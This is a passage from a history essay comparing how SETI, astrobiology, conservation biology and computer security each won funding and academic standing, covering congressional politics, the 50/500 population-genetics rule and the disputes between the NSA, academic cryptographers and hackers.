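By then the programme had changed its name twice more. NASA called it the Microwave Observing Project in the 1980s, and in 1992 Congress ordered it renamed the High Resolution Microwave Survey. Neither name mentioned aliens, but politicians still knew it was a search for them. Congressional staff spoke of a "giggle factor". They said that representatives could easily get their names in print by joking about little green men, according to Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding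 Future*. Representative Silvio Conte said that anyone who wanted evidence of aliens could buy a tabloid for 75 cents.

Supporters had good answers to some of the objections. The search took less than 0.1 percent of NASA's budget, and panels of astronomers had recommended it in surveys of their field's priorities for the 1980s and 1990s. Waiting would make the work harder, because new communications satellites were filling the frequencies it used with noise. Garn, who had flown on the space shuttle after making his joke in 1981, helped save the programme from cancellation in 1992.

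The search lost its funding the next year. At a budget hearing, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada told NASA's new head, Daniel Goldin, that something in his budget "doesn't pass the smell test", according to the broadcaster KQED. SETI researchers tried for over a year to arrange a meeting with Bryan, but he never met them. On 22 September 1993 he proposed a last-minute amendment to end the search, arguing that the money would build 150 houses in Nevada. The Senate agreed, and Congress left NASA $1 million to close the programme down. NASA's budget figures put its total spending on SETI at $56.9 million, while Billingham gives just under $78 million.

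Stephen Garber, who wrote the political history in the same NASA volume, thinks the science was sound and the programme was cancelled for political reasons. One reason he gives is that it was too small to have big contractors who would lobby for it. This cannot have been decisive, because Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a multibillion-dollar particle accelerator, at about the same time. Garber's other explanation is stronger. SETI researchers used the tools of radio astronomy to answer a question about biology, and neither discipline fully supported them. SETI had eminent supporters, but no discipline would have lost much if it disappeared. One observer told Garber that the average radio astronomer considered SETI a distraction. Some planetary scientists, whose NASA division had just taken over the programme, did not want SETI's troubles to taint their own work.

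Some biologists were openly hostile. Ernst Mayr, a prominent evolutionary biologist, called the search "hopeless", noting that only one of the about 50 billion species that have lived on Earth has developed technology. Sagan conceded that the odds might be low but thought only a search could settle the matter. He also objected to the suggestion that "biologists know better", since the search depends on physics and engineering. Mayr's figure shows that technology is rare on Earth, but nobody can calculate from one planet how rare it is in a galaxy. The astronomer Robert Rood put the chance of other intelligent life in our galaxy at 3 percent and still went on to search for it.

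### The cost of private money

Oliver, a former vice-president of Hewlett-Packard, raised $7.5 million from wealthy Californians within months. The SETI Institute, a non-profit that had been a NASA contractor, took over the search of selected stars and renamed it Project Phoenix. Nobody paid for the survey of the whole sky, so it ended.

Project Phoenix examined about 800 stars between 1995 and 2004 and found no signal. This is very weak evidence about whether other civilisations exist. Drake estimated that the galaxy has about 10,000 detectable civilisations among its roughly 300 billion stars, or one for every 30 million stars. If the Phoenix stars were typical, the chance that any of them had such a civilisation was about 1 in 37,500. If careful selection made each star a hundred times more likely than average to have one, the chance was still below 0.3 percent. President Clinton's science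 adviser was therefore wrong to say in 1994 that astronomers would probably have detected any obvious signal by then. But the same arithmetic shows that the search was very unlikely to succeed, even on Drake's optimistic figure.

Private donors were generous but unpredictable. In 2001 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $25 million towards a planned array of 350 dishes. The SETI Institute raised another $25 million and had built 42 of the dishes by 2007. In 2011 it had to shut the array for most of the year when the National Science Foundation and the state of California cut their support. The array reopened after a public appeal raised $200,000 and the US Air Force agreed to use it too.

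The largest pledge came in July 2015, when the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years for a project called Breakthrough Listen. The project paid $2 million a year for about a fifth of the observing time on a large telescope in West Virginia, according to The Space Review's *A funding breakthrough for SETI*. Drake was pleased that SETI researchers could finally plan ahead and hire people after years of being "poverty stricken". He still advised astronomers to combine SETI with ordinary research, because "you don't get pay raises when you don't produce results".

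*Searches for Technosignatures* (Wright, 2019) gives the clearest account of what the field lost. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State, found that only five people in the United States had ever earned a PhD in the physical sciences mainly for work on SETI. Four of them had trained under one Harvard professor, and only two of the five were still astronomers. He knew of two regular graduate courses in the subject worldwide. Federal agencies had made nine grants for actual searches since 1993, the first of which began in 2001. The grants totaled $4.7 million, or about $260,000 a year from 2001 on. Most people who published on SETI did so in their spare time.

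Private money can pay for telescopes, but much of the work it supported took place outside universities, with no students to train. Wright, who has an obvious interest in more funding, also described how the shortage sustains itself. With few researchers, the field produces few detailed proposals, which officials may take as a sign that the subject has little merit. In *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2019), even Breakthrough Listen's researchers asked for public money so that SETI could become "a truly integral part of the academic enterprise".

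### Astrobiology's broader questions

Goldin could not save SETI in 1993, but a few years later he became astrobiology's most important patron. In August 1996 scientists announced that ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica, might contain fossilised microbes. Vice-President Al Gore chaired a meeting where experts discussed what such a discovery would mean. NASA started a formal astrobiology programme that year and opened the NASA Astrobiology Institute in 1998.

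NASA backed astrobiology even though nobody has proved that the meteorite contains fossils. NASA's *Astrobiology*, an official history, records that before the announcement Goldin had already named Ames the lead centre for the subject and asked it to explore ideas for an institute. The announcement probably made the plan easier to fund. SpaceRef's *Saving Astrobiology at NASA*, an admiring account, reports that the announcement affected Goldin personally and that he then recruited a Nobel laureate to run the institute.

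In 1995 astronomers found a planet orbiting the star 51 Pegasi, and by July 2013 they had confirmed more than 800 planets outside our solar system. These discoveries made life elsewhere a more practical subject for research, but they helped the case for SETI just as much, because they gave astronomers specific places to point their telescopes. Public money still went almost entirely to astrobiology, so the new evidence cannot explain why the two fields were funded so differently.

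Astrobiology's breadth explains more of its success in winning funding. NASA defines the field to include the origin and early evolution of life on Earth, the chemistry that came before life, and the search for habitable places in the solar system and beyond. Geologists who study Earth's oldest rocks can contribute, as can chemists who try to make the building blocks of a cell. Their results are useful to geology and chemistry even if life exists only on Earth. This largely removes Simpson's objection, because much of the subject matter plainly exists.

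It also gave the field supporters in many places. Outside reviewers chose the institute's teams, which were spread across universities and laboratories around the country rather than housed on one campus. *The NASA Astrobiology Institute* (2003) counts 16 teams, plus five international partners. These researchers could keep their posts in established departments, as complexity scientists do, but they had a steady public funder. By 2019, according to Wright, astrobiology also had PhD programs and textbooks.

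SETI had useful by-products too. Its engineers improved radio receivers, and its false alarms led astronomers to unfamiliar natural objects. When astronomers first detected pulsars, the rapidly spinning remains of dead stars, they half-jokingly labelled them "LGM", for little green men. But doctoral students could not plan a thesis around discovering such objects by accident.

### Keeping SETI out

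Astrobiologists had reason to distance themselves from a programme that Congress had ridiculed. In the mid-1990s the SETI Institute put its own astrobiology work in a separate centre, which Garber suggests may have been a way to protect it politically. Oliver, one of SETI's founders, died in 1995 and left the institute a large bequest, which helped to pay for its astrobiology.

NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy said that "Traditional SETI is not part of astrobiology", and gave as one reason that private donors already funded SETI well. From 2015 to 2017, NASA's annual calls for research proposals mentioned SETI only to exclude it from two programmes, one on exobiology and one on planets around other stars. Wright objected that NASA's own definition of astrobiology covered the future of life in the universe, which on Earth includes technology. He added that Breakthrough Listen had spent far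 less than its pledge, and that private funding has no bearing on whether research is good.

He was right that the boundary was hard to justify scientifically. NASA had not been consistent about it, since its 2008 astrobiology plan included looking for signs of distant technologies. NASA more likely acted out of fear, because by Wright's account Bryan had let the agency know that including a SETI programme in any future budget would put all its funding at risk.

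### "Technosignatures"

In 2007 Jill Tarter, an astronomer and former chief scientist of NASA's search, proposed the word "technosignatures". She modelled it on "biosignatures", the astrobiologists' term for detectable signs of life. A technosignature is any detectable sign of technology, such as a radio transmission, industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere or the waste heat of enormous machines.

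The word "technosignatures" caught on in Washington about ten years later. In 2018 members of the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would have required NASA to include technosignatures in its research, and NASA held a workshop in anticipation. Michael New, a senior NASA official, said there that people at the agency associated "SETI" with the cancelled radio survey, while the newer term "doesn't provoke as many antibodies". Early in 2019 NASA invited proposals on technosignatures in the two programmes that had excluded SETI, although the exobiology programme still refused radio searches.

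Earlier name changes had done little for SETI. "High Resolution Microwave Survey" was a blander name for the same radio search, and Congress cancelled the project within a year. "Technosignatures" probably worked better because it also described a wider range of research, some of which astronomers can do with data they collect for other purposes. For example, an astronomer who measures a planet's atmosphere to look for oxygen can also check for pollutants. It may also have helped that Bryan had left the Senate long before.

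Even so, the new word did more to win permission for these searches than to fund them. The bill did not become law. A 2019 proposal to give NASA $10 million a year for such searches, in partnership with private donors, failed in committee, according to *Searches for Technosignatures in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2019). NASA also told its auditors that year that astronomers' surveys in 2001 and 2010 had expressed support for SETI, but that none since 1991 had recommended that NASA fund it.

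The name "astrobiology" may also have mattered less than it seems. According to SpaceRef, many exobiologists dismissed it as a buzzword and expected little to change except the name of the office that handled their grants. They were wrong, but mainly because Goldin funded work under the new name and NASA recruited people from many disciplines. Congress had never cancelled exobiology under its old name, and NASA still had a grant programme called Exobiology in 2019. Astrobiology's breadth gave it lasting support, and Goldin's patronage made it grow quickly. It is harder to say how the field would have done with only one of these advantages.

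### Both fields in 2026

Astrobiology is now a separate field with strong links to older disciplines, but it still depends heavily on NASA. In January 2026 the agency announced that it would stop funding several independent groups that advise it on planetary science, according to Scientific American's *NASA quietly ends financial support for planetary science groups*. The groups' subjects include the exploration of Mars and of moons with oceans, the main places in the solar system where astrobiologists hope to find life. Mars Sample Return, NASA's joint project with Europe to bring Martian rocks to Earth, also ended that year.

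SETI has regained some official respectability. In 2009 NASA ended its web page on the history of SETI by stating its interest in astrobiology and in whether we are alone. In the current version, NASA states an interest in "astrobiology and technosignatures". Breakthrough Listen moved its headquarters to the University of Oxford in 2023, giving the field a base in a major physics department. But SETI remains marginal by the measures that matter most to a young researcher, because it has few courses or jobs of its own.

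The ten years of Milner's pledge have passed, but Breakthrough Listen was still publishing news from Oxford in March 2026. In June the SETI Institute (2026) announced $1 million in grants to its own staff for work on astrobiology, planets around other stars and public engagement.

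## How conservation biology combined science with a declared mission

Conservation biologists study how human activity threatens plants, animals and ecosystems, and how to prevent the losses. Sceptics told SETI researchers that their subject might not exist, but conservation biologists never faced this objection, because anyone could see that species were disappearing. However, they said openly that they wanted to prevent the losses, which disturbed many scientists who thought that researchers should not take sides.

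### From San Diego to a society

In the 1970s the US government began to need much more advice from biologists. Congress required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions, and the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave scientists a large role in identifying threatened species and planning their recovery. Wildlife biologists were the obvious people to ask, because their field had been an academic discipline since the 1930s. But most of their programmes concentrated on animals that people hunted and on a few pests. According to Morrison's *Wildlife Conservation and Restoration Ecology* (1995), this created an impression that wildlife biologists were ill-equipped to study anything else.

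Michael Soulé, a biologist at the University of California, San Diego, thought population biologists could help. In September 1978 he held a four-day, invitation-only conference, expecting 50 to 70 people. In UC San Diego's press release, *Michael Soule organized International Conference on Research in Conservation Biology* (1978), he called conservation "an area overdue for the application of existing theory and technology". At a banquet in a wild animal park, he urged academics, zookeepers and conservationists to join forces. His speech drew controversy and criticism, according to Van Dyke's *The History and Distinctions of Conservation Biology* (2008).

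The group met again in Michigan in May 1985. The organisers had already set up committees to consider a society and a journal, and at the end of the meeting the participants voted to form the society. The journal, *Conservation Biology*, began in 1987 with David Ehrenfeld as editor. That June more than 200 people came to the society's first annual meeting, as Curt Meine recounts in a chapter of Sodhi and Ehrlich's *Conservation Biology for All* (2010). Universities soon started graduate programmes in the field, and foundations changed their priorities to support it.

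### Acting before the facts are in

In *What is Conservation Biology?*, Soulé (1985) called the new field a crisis discipline, in which people must act "before knowing all the facts". He compared its relation to ecology with surgery's relation to physiology. For example, the Indonesian government decided to create national parks in western New Guinea when loggers and settlers were moving quickly into the region. Biologists had never visited two of the largest areas they recommended, but thought these areas probably contained species found nowhere else. Later expeditions confirmed this. The government fixed the parks' boundaries in 1981, and by 1985 further development had ruled out all but minor changes to them, so Indonesia could have lost the parks by waiting for better evidence.

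Soulé proposed two sets of postulates. The functional ones are working assumptions about how nature behaves, based on evidence, theory and some intuition:

- Many species that live together evolved together and depend on one another, so the loss of one can lead to the loss of others.
- Many ecological processes fail in areas that are too small. A storm can destroy every patch of a habitat in a small reserve, but rarely in a large one.
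- Chance has more effect on small populations. Below about 10 to 30 individuals, a run of bad luck in births and deaths makes extinction much more likely.
- Nature reserves cannot keep large, rare animals indefinitely without help, because the reserves are too small and new animals seldom arrive from outside.

The normative postulates are value judgements that the diversity of organisms is good, ecological complexity is good, evolution is good, and biological diversity has intrinsic value, regardless of its usefulness to people. Soulé wrote that the first of these "cannot be tested or proven".

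Listing the two sets separately let readers agree that small populations often die out without agreeing that anyone should save them. But the separation was incomplete. Soulé acknowledged that his last two functional postulates contain an unstated assumption that species should keep their ability to evolve.

He also distinguished conservation from animal welfare and wanted the two to stay politically separate. He argued that conservationists protect species and natural processes, and that evolution cannot happen without hunger, disease and predation. This distinction was boundary work against a likely ally, but it also had a practical purpose, since reserve managers sometimes have to kill animals to protect a rare species.

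### "Old wine in a new bottle"

Foresters and wildlife managers complained that the newcomers were putting "old wine in a new bottle" and ignoring their long experience. Soulé had given them some cause by writing that economic aims dominated their disciplines and that they concentrated on a few valuable species, such as deer and timber trees. But Aldo Leopold, a founder of wildlife management, had told a joint meeting of ecologists and foresters in 1939 that nobody could sort species into useful and harmful ones. Wildlife managers could also say, correctly in Morrison's view, that they had been restoring habitats for decades.

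Other critics called conservation biology a fad that relied too heavily on models and had too little data to be of practical use. Academic scientists tended to look down on practical work. In a 2019 interview (Sridhar 2021, *Revisiting Soule 1985*), Soulé recalled that applied science had been "considered second-rate" until then. The founders therefore had to convince managers that their theory was useful and academics that practical work could be good science.

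The managers were right that many of the ideas were old, but few of them had worked on the plants and animals covered by the new environmental laws. Those laws brought what Morrison calls an enormous increase in funding for research on species that people do not hunt. He thinks the new society was able to form and quickly win acceptance partly because wildlife biologists seemed unable to do this research. This fits Abbott's account of how one group takes over a problem that another has neglected.

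### How many animals are enough?

Officials who had to protect a species wanted to know how large a population it needed. Population geneticists already had some of the mathematics.

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Heterozygosity, a common measure of genetic variation, is the chance that the two copies differ. An idealised population of N adults that mate at random has 2N copies of each gene. An offspring's two copies have a 1/(2N) chance of coming from the same copy in the previous generation, in which case they are identical. Heterozygosity therefore falls by that fraction each generation.

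In real populations some animals leave far more offspring than others, so geneticists replace N with the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of the idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. Using a formula given by Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, a herd of 10 males and 90 females has an effective size of only 36, because half of the next generation's genes come from the ten males. After t generations, the share of the original heterozygosity that remains is

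(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

| Ne | Loss per generation | Share left after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 50 | 1% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 99.5% |

In 1980 Soulé and the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed an effective size of at least 50 to protect a population in the short term from inbreeding depression, the loss of health and fertility that occurs when offspring inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. They relied mostly on the opinion of animal breeders. According to the University of Maryland lecture slide *How much inbreeding is tolerable?*, research on farm animals suggested that natural selection could offset the damage if inbreeding rose by no more than 1 percent per generation.

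Franklin proposed 500 for the long term, so that a species would keep its ability to adapt. Mutation adds new variation to a trait in every generation, while chance removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of what is there. If V is the existing genetic variation and M is the amount that mutation adds, the two balance when

M = V/(2Ne), or Ne = V/(2M)

If mutation adds a thousandth of the existing variation each generation, the answer is 500.

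The "50/500 rule" gave officials two simple numbers, and other scientists could check the reasoning whether or not they shared Soulé's values. Still, the second number matters only to people who want species to keep evolving.

### A dispute over the thresholds

Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook argued in *Genetics in conservation management* (2014) that both numbers were too low. Inbreeding usually does more harm in the wild than on a farm. Using an estimate of this harm, they predicted that five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce a wild population's fitness (its overall success at surviving and reproducing) by 26 percent. In one experiment they cite, a 5 percent rise in inbreeding raised the share of plant populations that died out from 25 to 69 percent.

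They considered a 10 percent loss of fitness tolerable. They calculated that keeping the loss to that level requires an effective size of 142, but they recommended at least 100 because the data were limited and natural selection might remove some of the harmful genes. For the long term, they recommended at least 1,000. They argued that Franklin's calculation applied to traits that have little effect on survival, whereas adaptation depends on traits that directly affect survival and reproduction.

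Franklin, Fred Allendorf and Ian Jamieson defended the original rule. In reply, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) called their own figures conservative and wrote that the evidence might justify more than doubling the rule's figures. The dispute has practical consequences because the rule helped to shape the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's list of threatened species. Under one of the list's criteria, a declining species qualifies as endangered if it has fewer than 2,500 mature individuals. Frankham and colleagues wanted to raise that threshold to 5,000.

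Some conservationists worried that higher population thresholds would make species that could never reach them look hopeless. Bradshaw (2014), in *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few*, replied that extinctions were already happening and that people would have to be clever about where they spent their money. A population below the threshold is not certain to die out. Hunters reduced the northern elephant seal to perhaps 20 animals in the 1890s, and the species survived, although it lost about 88 percent of its heterozygosity, according to a genomic study described by Allendorf (2025) in *Fifty Years of Conservation Genetics*. The seal's survival suggests that the thresholds are better for comparing risks than for deciding which species to abandon, but one lucky species does not refute the rule, since nobody can sample the species that disappeared.

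The figure of 500 is now part of international policy. Governments that belong to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on a new framework in 2022, and one of its indicators is the proportion of populations within each species that have an effective size above 500. Few countries have genetic data for most of their species, so they often have to estimate effective size by multiplying a count of adults by a ratio. Frankham and colleagues suggest a default ratio of 0.1 to 0.2. A population of 3,000 adults would meet the threshold at 0.2, with an estimated effective size of 600, but not at 0.1, which gives 300. A country's results can therefore depend heavily on which ratio its officials choose.

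### Does advocacy damage credibility?

Many conservation biologists defend their mission by comparing themselves to doctors. The Society for Conservation Biology's *The Soul(é) of Conservation* points out that nobody doubts the integrity of medicine because doctors want their patients to live. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that caring about a result makes research unscientific, but it works less well in politics, because patients usually want what their doctors want. When biologists advised on the old forests where the northern spotted owl lives, many of the people affected wanted to keep logging.

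Critics fear that if biologists campaign for a park, the public will stop trusting their estimates of how much land a species needs. On the other side, Meffe and Viederman (1995) argued in *Combining science and policy in conservation biology* that poor policy usually limits conservation more than lack of knowledge does. If they are right, species may be lost even if biologists protect their reputations by staying out of politics.

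John Kotcher and colleagues tested the critics' fear in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of more than 1,200 American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a recent finding to a call for a specific policy. Participants found him about equally credible after five of the six statements. His credibility fell when he called for more nuclear power plants, but not when he called for limits on power plants' carbon dioxide emissions. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

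Both calls were for specific policies, so people may have been reacting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy. The result is reassuring for scientists who occasionally speak out on a cause that many people support. It is less reassuring for a biologist who spends years in a dispute with ranchers or loggers, since the participants read only one statement and most had no livelihood at stake. The experiment also did not test whether wanting a particular result biases a scientist's research. Other scientists can guard against such bias in the usual way, by checking the data and calculations, as they did with the 50/500 rule.

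### Nature for itself or for people

Conservation biologists later disagreed about the mission. In *What is Conservation Science?*, Kareiva and Marvier (2012) revised Soulé's principles for a world that people dominate. They argued that the science has to consider people's role and treated conservation biology as one part of a broader "conservation science" that studies social and natural systems together.

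The two views often lead to the same decision. Someone who values nature for itself and someone who values it for people would both protect a forest that supplies a city with clean water. They are more likely to disagree about a dam that would provide cheap electricity but flood a valley where a rare snail lives.

Soulé did not accept the revision. He told Sridhar that Kareiva tended to focus on uses of science in commerce and industry, and less on its ethical or scientific side. In the same interview, however, he gave up part of his own position. In 1985 he had called intrinsic value the most fundamental of his normative postulates, but by 2019 he doubted that it existed and said the value of nature was "all about human psychology". He still held the other three postulates. His remaining disagreement with Kareiva and Marvier was therefore about what people should care about, which ecological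 data cannot settle.

### Why the field succeeded anyway

Conservation biology is now a separate field with its own society, journals, textbooks and degrees, and its ideas have spread into forestry, fisheries and urban planning. *A view of the global conservation job market* (Lucas, 2017) found that non-profit organisations offered the most positions and that academic jobs made up only 10 percent of the market. Soulé regretted that the field had become "more of a career path, rather than a passion", though young researchers in SETI might welcome such a career path.

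Legal demand was probably the main reason this was possible. The main American laws predated the 1978 conference and created both a need for advice and money for research. SETI also had eminent supporters and respectable methods, but no law required anyone to use its results. Meine describes conservation biology as largely a product of American institutions and individuals, which fits this explanation. However, the United States also had unusually well-funded universities, which might account for the same pattern.

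The borrowed methods, more than the laws, explain why a new society benefited when wildlife biologists already had departments and government posts. Population genetics and biogeography were established sciences that applied to any species, and they let the founders offer officials numbers as well as moral appeals. The effect of public support is harder to separate from that of the laws, because public support presumably helped to get them passed. Soulé noted in 1985 that Americans made over 100 million visits a year to zoos and 200 million to national parks.

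The law also made the field's values less of an obstacle. Government had already decided that the problem deserved attention, as it had with bioethics, whose practitioners Congress had recently given an official role. An official who consulted a conservation biologist about an endangered bird did not have to believe that biological diversity has intrinsic value, because Congress had already made protecting the bird part of the job.

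## How computer security turned military and hacker knowledge into an academic field

Environmental laws gave conservation biologists official customers. Researchers in computer security, who study how to protect computers and their data from misuse, had one in the US military. But the military kept some of what it knew secret, and in the 1970s mathematicians and computer scientists at universities began to invent powerful codes without asking the military's permission. Hackers, who explored other people's computers for fun and often illegally, knew more than most professors about how real systems failed. These groups distrusted one another, and the government threatened at least one professor with prison and arrested many hackers before their knowledge was combined.

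### The Pentagon's shared computers

At first, computer security mostly meant controlling who could enter the computer room. In the 1960s time-sharing systems let many people use one machine at once, and the armed forces worried that someone without clearance would reach secret files. In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency organised a task force, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), treated security as a property of a whole installation, including its staff and procedures, so officials would have to judge each case separately. According to the preface, everything in the report could be found in a well-stocked technical library. The Pentagon still marked it Confidential, because readers might take it for official policy. RAND reissued it for the public in October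 1979.

Air Force testers had broken into every commercial system they tried, and repairing the flaws they found was not enough because nobody knew how many were left. The Air Force wanted something it could build, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that would check every attempt by a program to read or change data. The monitor had to be impossible for programs to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to examine completely. These conditions gave engineers a specific goal, but a monitor also needs rules about which attempts to allow.

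### No reading up, no writing down

Bell and LaPadula set out the best-known rules in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and wanted "precise notions" of security and compromise. According to METU's lecture notes, *Data Protection and Security*, the two main rules are that users may not read information above their own level and may not write information to a lower one.

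With only two levels, Secret and Unclassified, the rules work like this:

| User's current level | Read Secret file | Read Unclassified file | Write to Secret file | Write to Unclassified file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unclassified | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on reading up stops a clerk without clearance from opening a secret war plan. Even if a general with clearance is loyal, a program she runs might copy the plan into an Unclassified file, where the clerk could read it. The ban on writing down blocks that copy, whether or not anyone intended a leak. This ban is inconvenient, because the general has to switch to the lower level before she can write the clerk an ordinary memo. The two rules protect secrecy but not accuracy, so on their own they would let the clerk overwrite the war plan with nonsense.

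Because Bell and LaPadula had stated their rules mathematically, other researchers could look for mistakes. In 1987 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary system that lowers every user and file to the lowest level as soon as anyone asks for access. This system never breaks either rule, yet anyone can read everything. Bell disputed the criticism. According to *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017), McLean thought the field had split between people who used the model to explore one possible meaning of security and people who believed it captured the real meaning. He complained that researchers protected weak foundations by appealing to assumptions "which everybody knows about".

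### A quarrel over codes

Cryptographers study how to protect messages with codes. Traditionally, two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message to them, and keeps a second, private key for decoding it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon found a practical way to do it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was used to few outsiders studying the subject.

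Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson panel's report on scientific secrecy, describes a dispute over a 1977 symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that included several papers on cryptography. Beforehand, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution under arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the disputed work included research by Hellman's group. The institute went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would have to support them legally. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's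 finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order, which said he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he revealed how the device worked to anyone except federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

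There was also a dispute over who could fund cryptography research. In 1975 a researcher asked whether only the NSA had the legal authority to do so, and lawyers at the National Science Foundation found no basis for that restriction. The foundation agreed in 1977 to send the NSA proposals for comment, but said it would disregard any advice to reject a proposal unless the NSA gave reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and the NSA suggested that the two men talk to it about funding instead. Depending on the NSA for money would have given the agency much more control over what they published.

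The foundation funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to let officials see any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while they decided. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a change before Rivest accepted his grant in September 1981.

Meanwhile, a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer looked for a general settlement. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. Authors who disagreed with the NSA's advice could appeal to a five-person committee, and they would remain free to publish whatever the outcome. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary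 system would lead to a compulsory one.

By late 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" discovery might be published. The arrangement suited an unusually small field, in which a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year. Like the Corson panel's bargain, it let the government object to papers but not block them. The government never made the review compulsory, though it continued to restrict exports of encryption products.

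### What universities added

Academic cryptographers also made "secure" much more precise. Their definitions begin with an attacker model, which states what the attacker knows, what he can do and what would count as success. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed a definition that researchers often explain as a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
2. A referee picks one at random, encodes it and shows the attacker the result.
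3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Someone who guesses blindly is right half the time. The code is secure in this sense if every attacker with realistic computing power satisfies

chance of a correct guess ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is too small to matter. This is a demanding standard. A public-key code that always encodes a message the same way fails it, even if nobody can work backwards from the result to the message.

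A cryptographer proves a code secure by showing that anyone who could win the game noticeably more than half the time could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is extremely hard. The proof depends on that belief being correct, and it covers only the attacks that the attacker model allows. But critics can see exactly what to challenge, which was rarely true of a manufacturer's claim that its product was secure.

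Researchers inside and outside the military could now argue about such definitions and criticise one another's work openly at their own conferences. The IEEE started an annual symposium on security and privacy in 1980, and cryptographers started a yearly conference in Santa Barbara in 1981. In 1987 an essay by Donald Good called for clearer definitions and for proofs that apply to "the real, running system". A workshop on the foundations of computer security credits the essay with inspiring it.

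### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It seems to have spread much faster than he intended and overloaded the machines it reached. A common estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected, but this was little better than a guess. Morris's father was a well-known security expert at the NSA. A court convicted the younger Morris of a federal crime, and he later became a professor at MIT.

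The worm made security an urgent problem for universities and companies that had no military secrets. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, a permanent office that took reports of attacks from civilians and warned users. Most of the growth in demand for security staff came later, as businesses moved onto the internet in the 1990s.

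CERT's warnings also annoyed many of the people who needed them. Its staff checked each reported flaw and sometimes removed details before publishing, so administrators could learn that their system had a problem but not what it was.

### Hackers go public

Police arrested many hackers in the late 1980s and early 1990s. By September 1998, large companies were paying some former hackers well to look for weaknesses in their networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers*. *Wearing Many Hats*, a 2022 study by Goerzen and Coleman based on archives and dozens of interviews, attributes this change to hackers publishing the flaws they found and working on their public image. In a Shostack + Friends Blog post, also titled *Wearing Many Hats*, a security specialist who was there for much of this history says the study captured it well.

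The main place to publish was Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in November 1993. Its members believed in "full disclosure", the idea that people fix flaws sooner if everyone can read about them. The first reply on the list came from a mathematician at the University of Florida, who was glad to get the facts "without a bunch of legal noise". Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes the list as a place where hackers, computer scientists, administrators and software companies traded knowledge. A hacker with no degree could earn respect there because other members could check that his findings were correct. Opponents said full disclosure helped criminals and amounted to extorting software companies. It probably did help some criminals, but companies had often ignored private warnings.

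Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. In July 1997 some of its employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of its hacker critics, who were in town for the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences. One guest called the dinner a "good first effort". Another, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, nearly walked out after seven minutes.

On 19 May 1998, Mudge and six other members of L0pht, a Boston group that called itself a hacker think tank, testified to the US Senate. The National Security Archive (2019) calls this one of the first congressional hearings specifically about cybersecurity. In Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), one member recalls insisting that everyone buy a suit, and another was afraid that officials might "haul us away". The seven testified under their hacker names, and Hackcurio's *Hacker Depictions* describes laughter in the room as the chairman, Fred Thompson, read the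 names out.

The group's most famous claim was that it could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. Mudge said they had already told several government agencies about the problem. He also testified that many companies did not improve their software until L0pht published its findings (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Weak Computer Security in Government*, 1998). The group wanted companies to be liable for insecure products. Thompson told them it was appropriate for people like them to "demonstrate that the emperor has no clothes".

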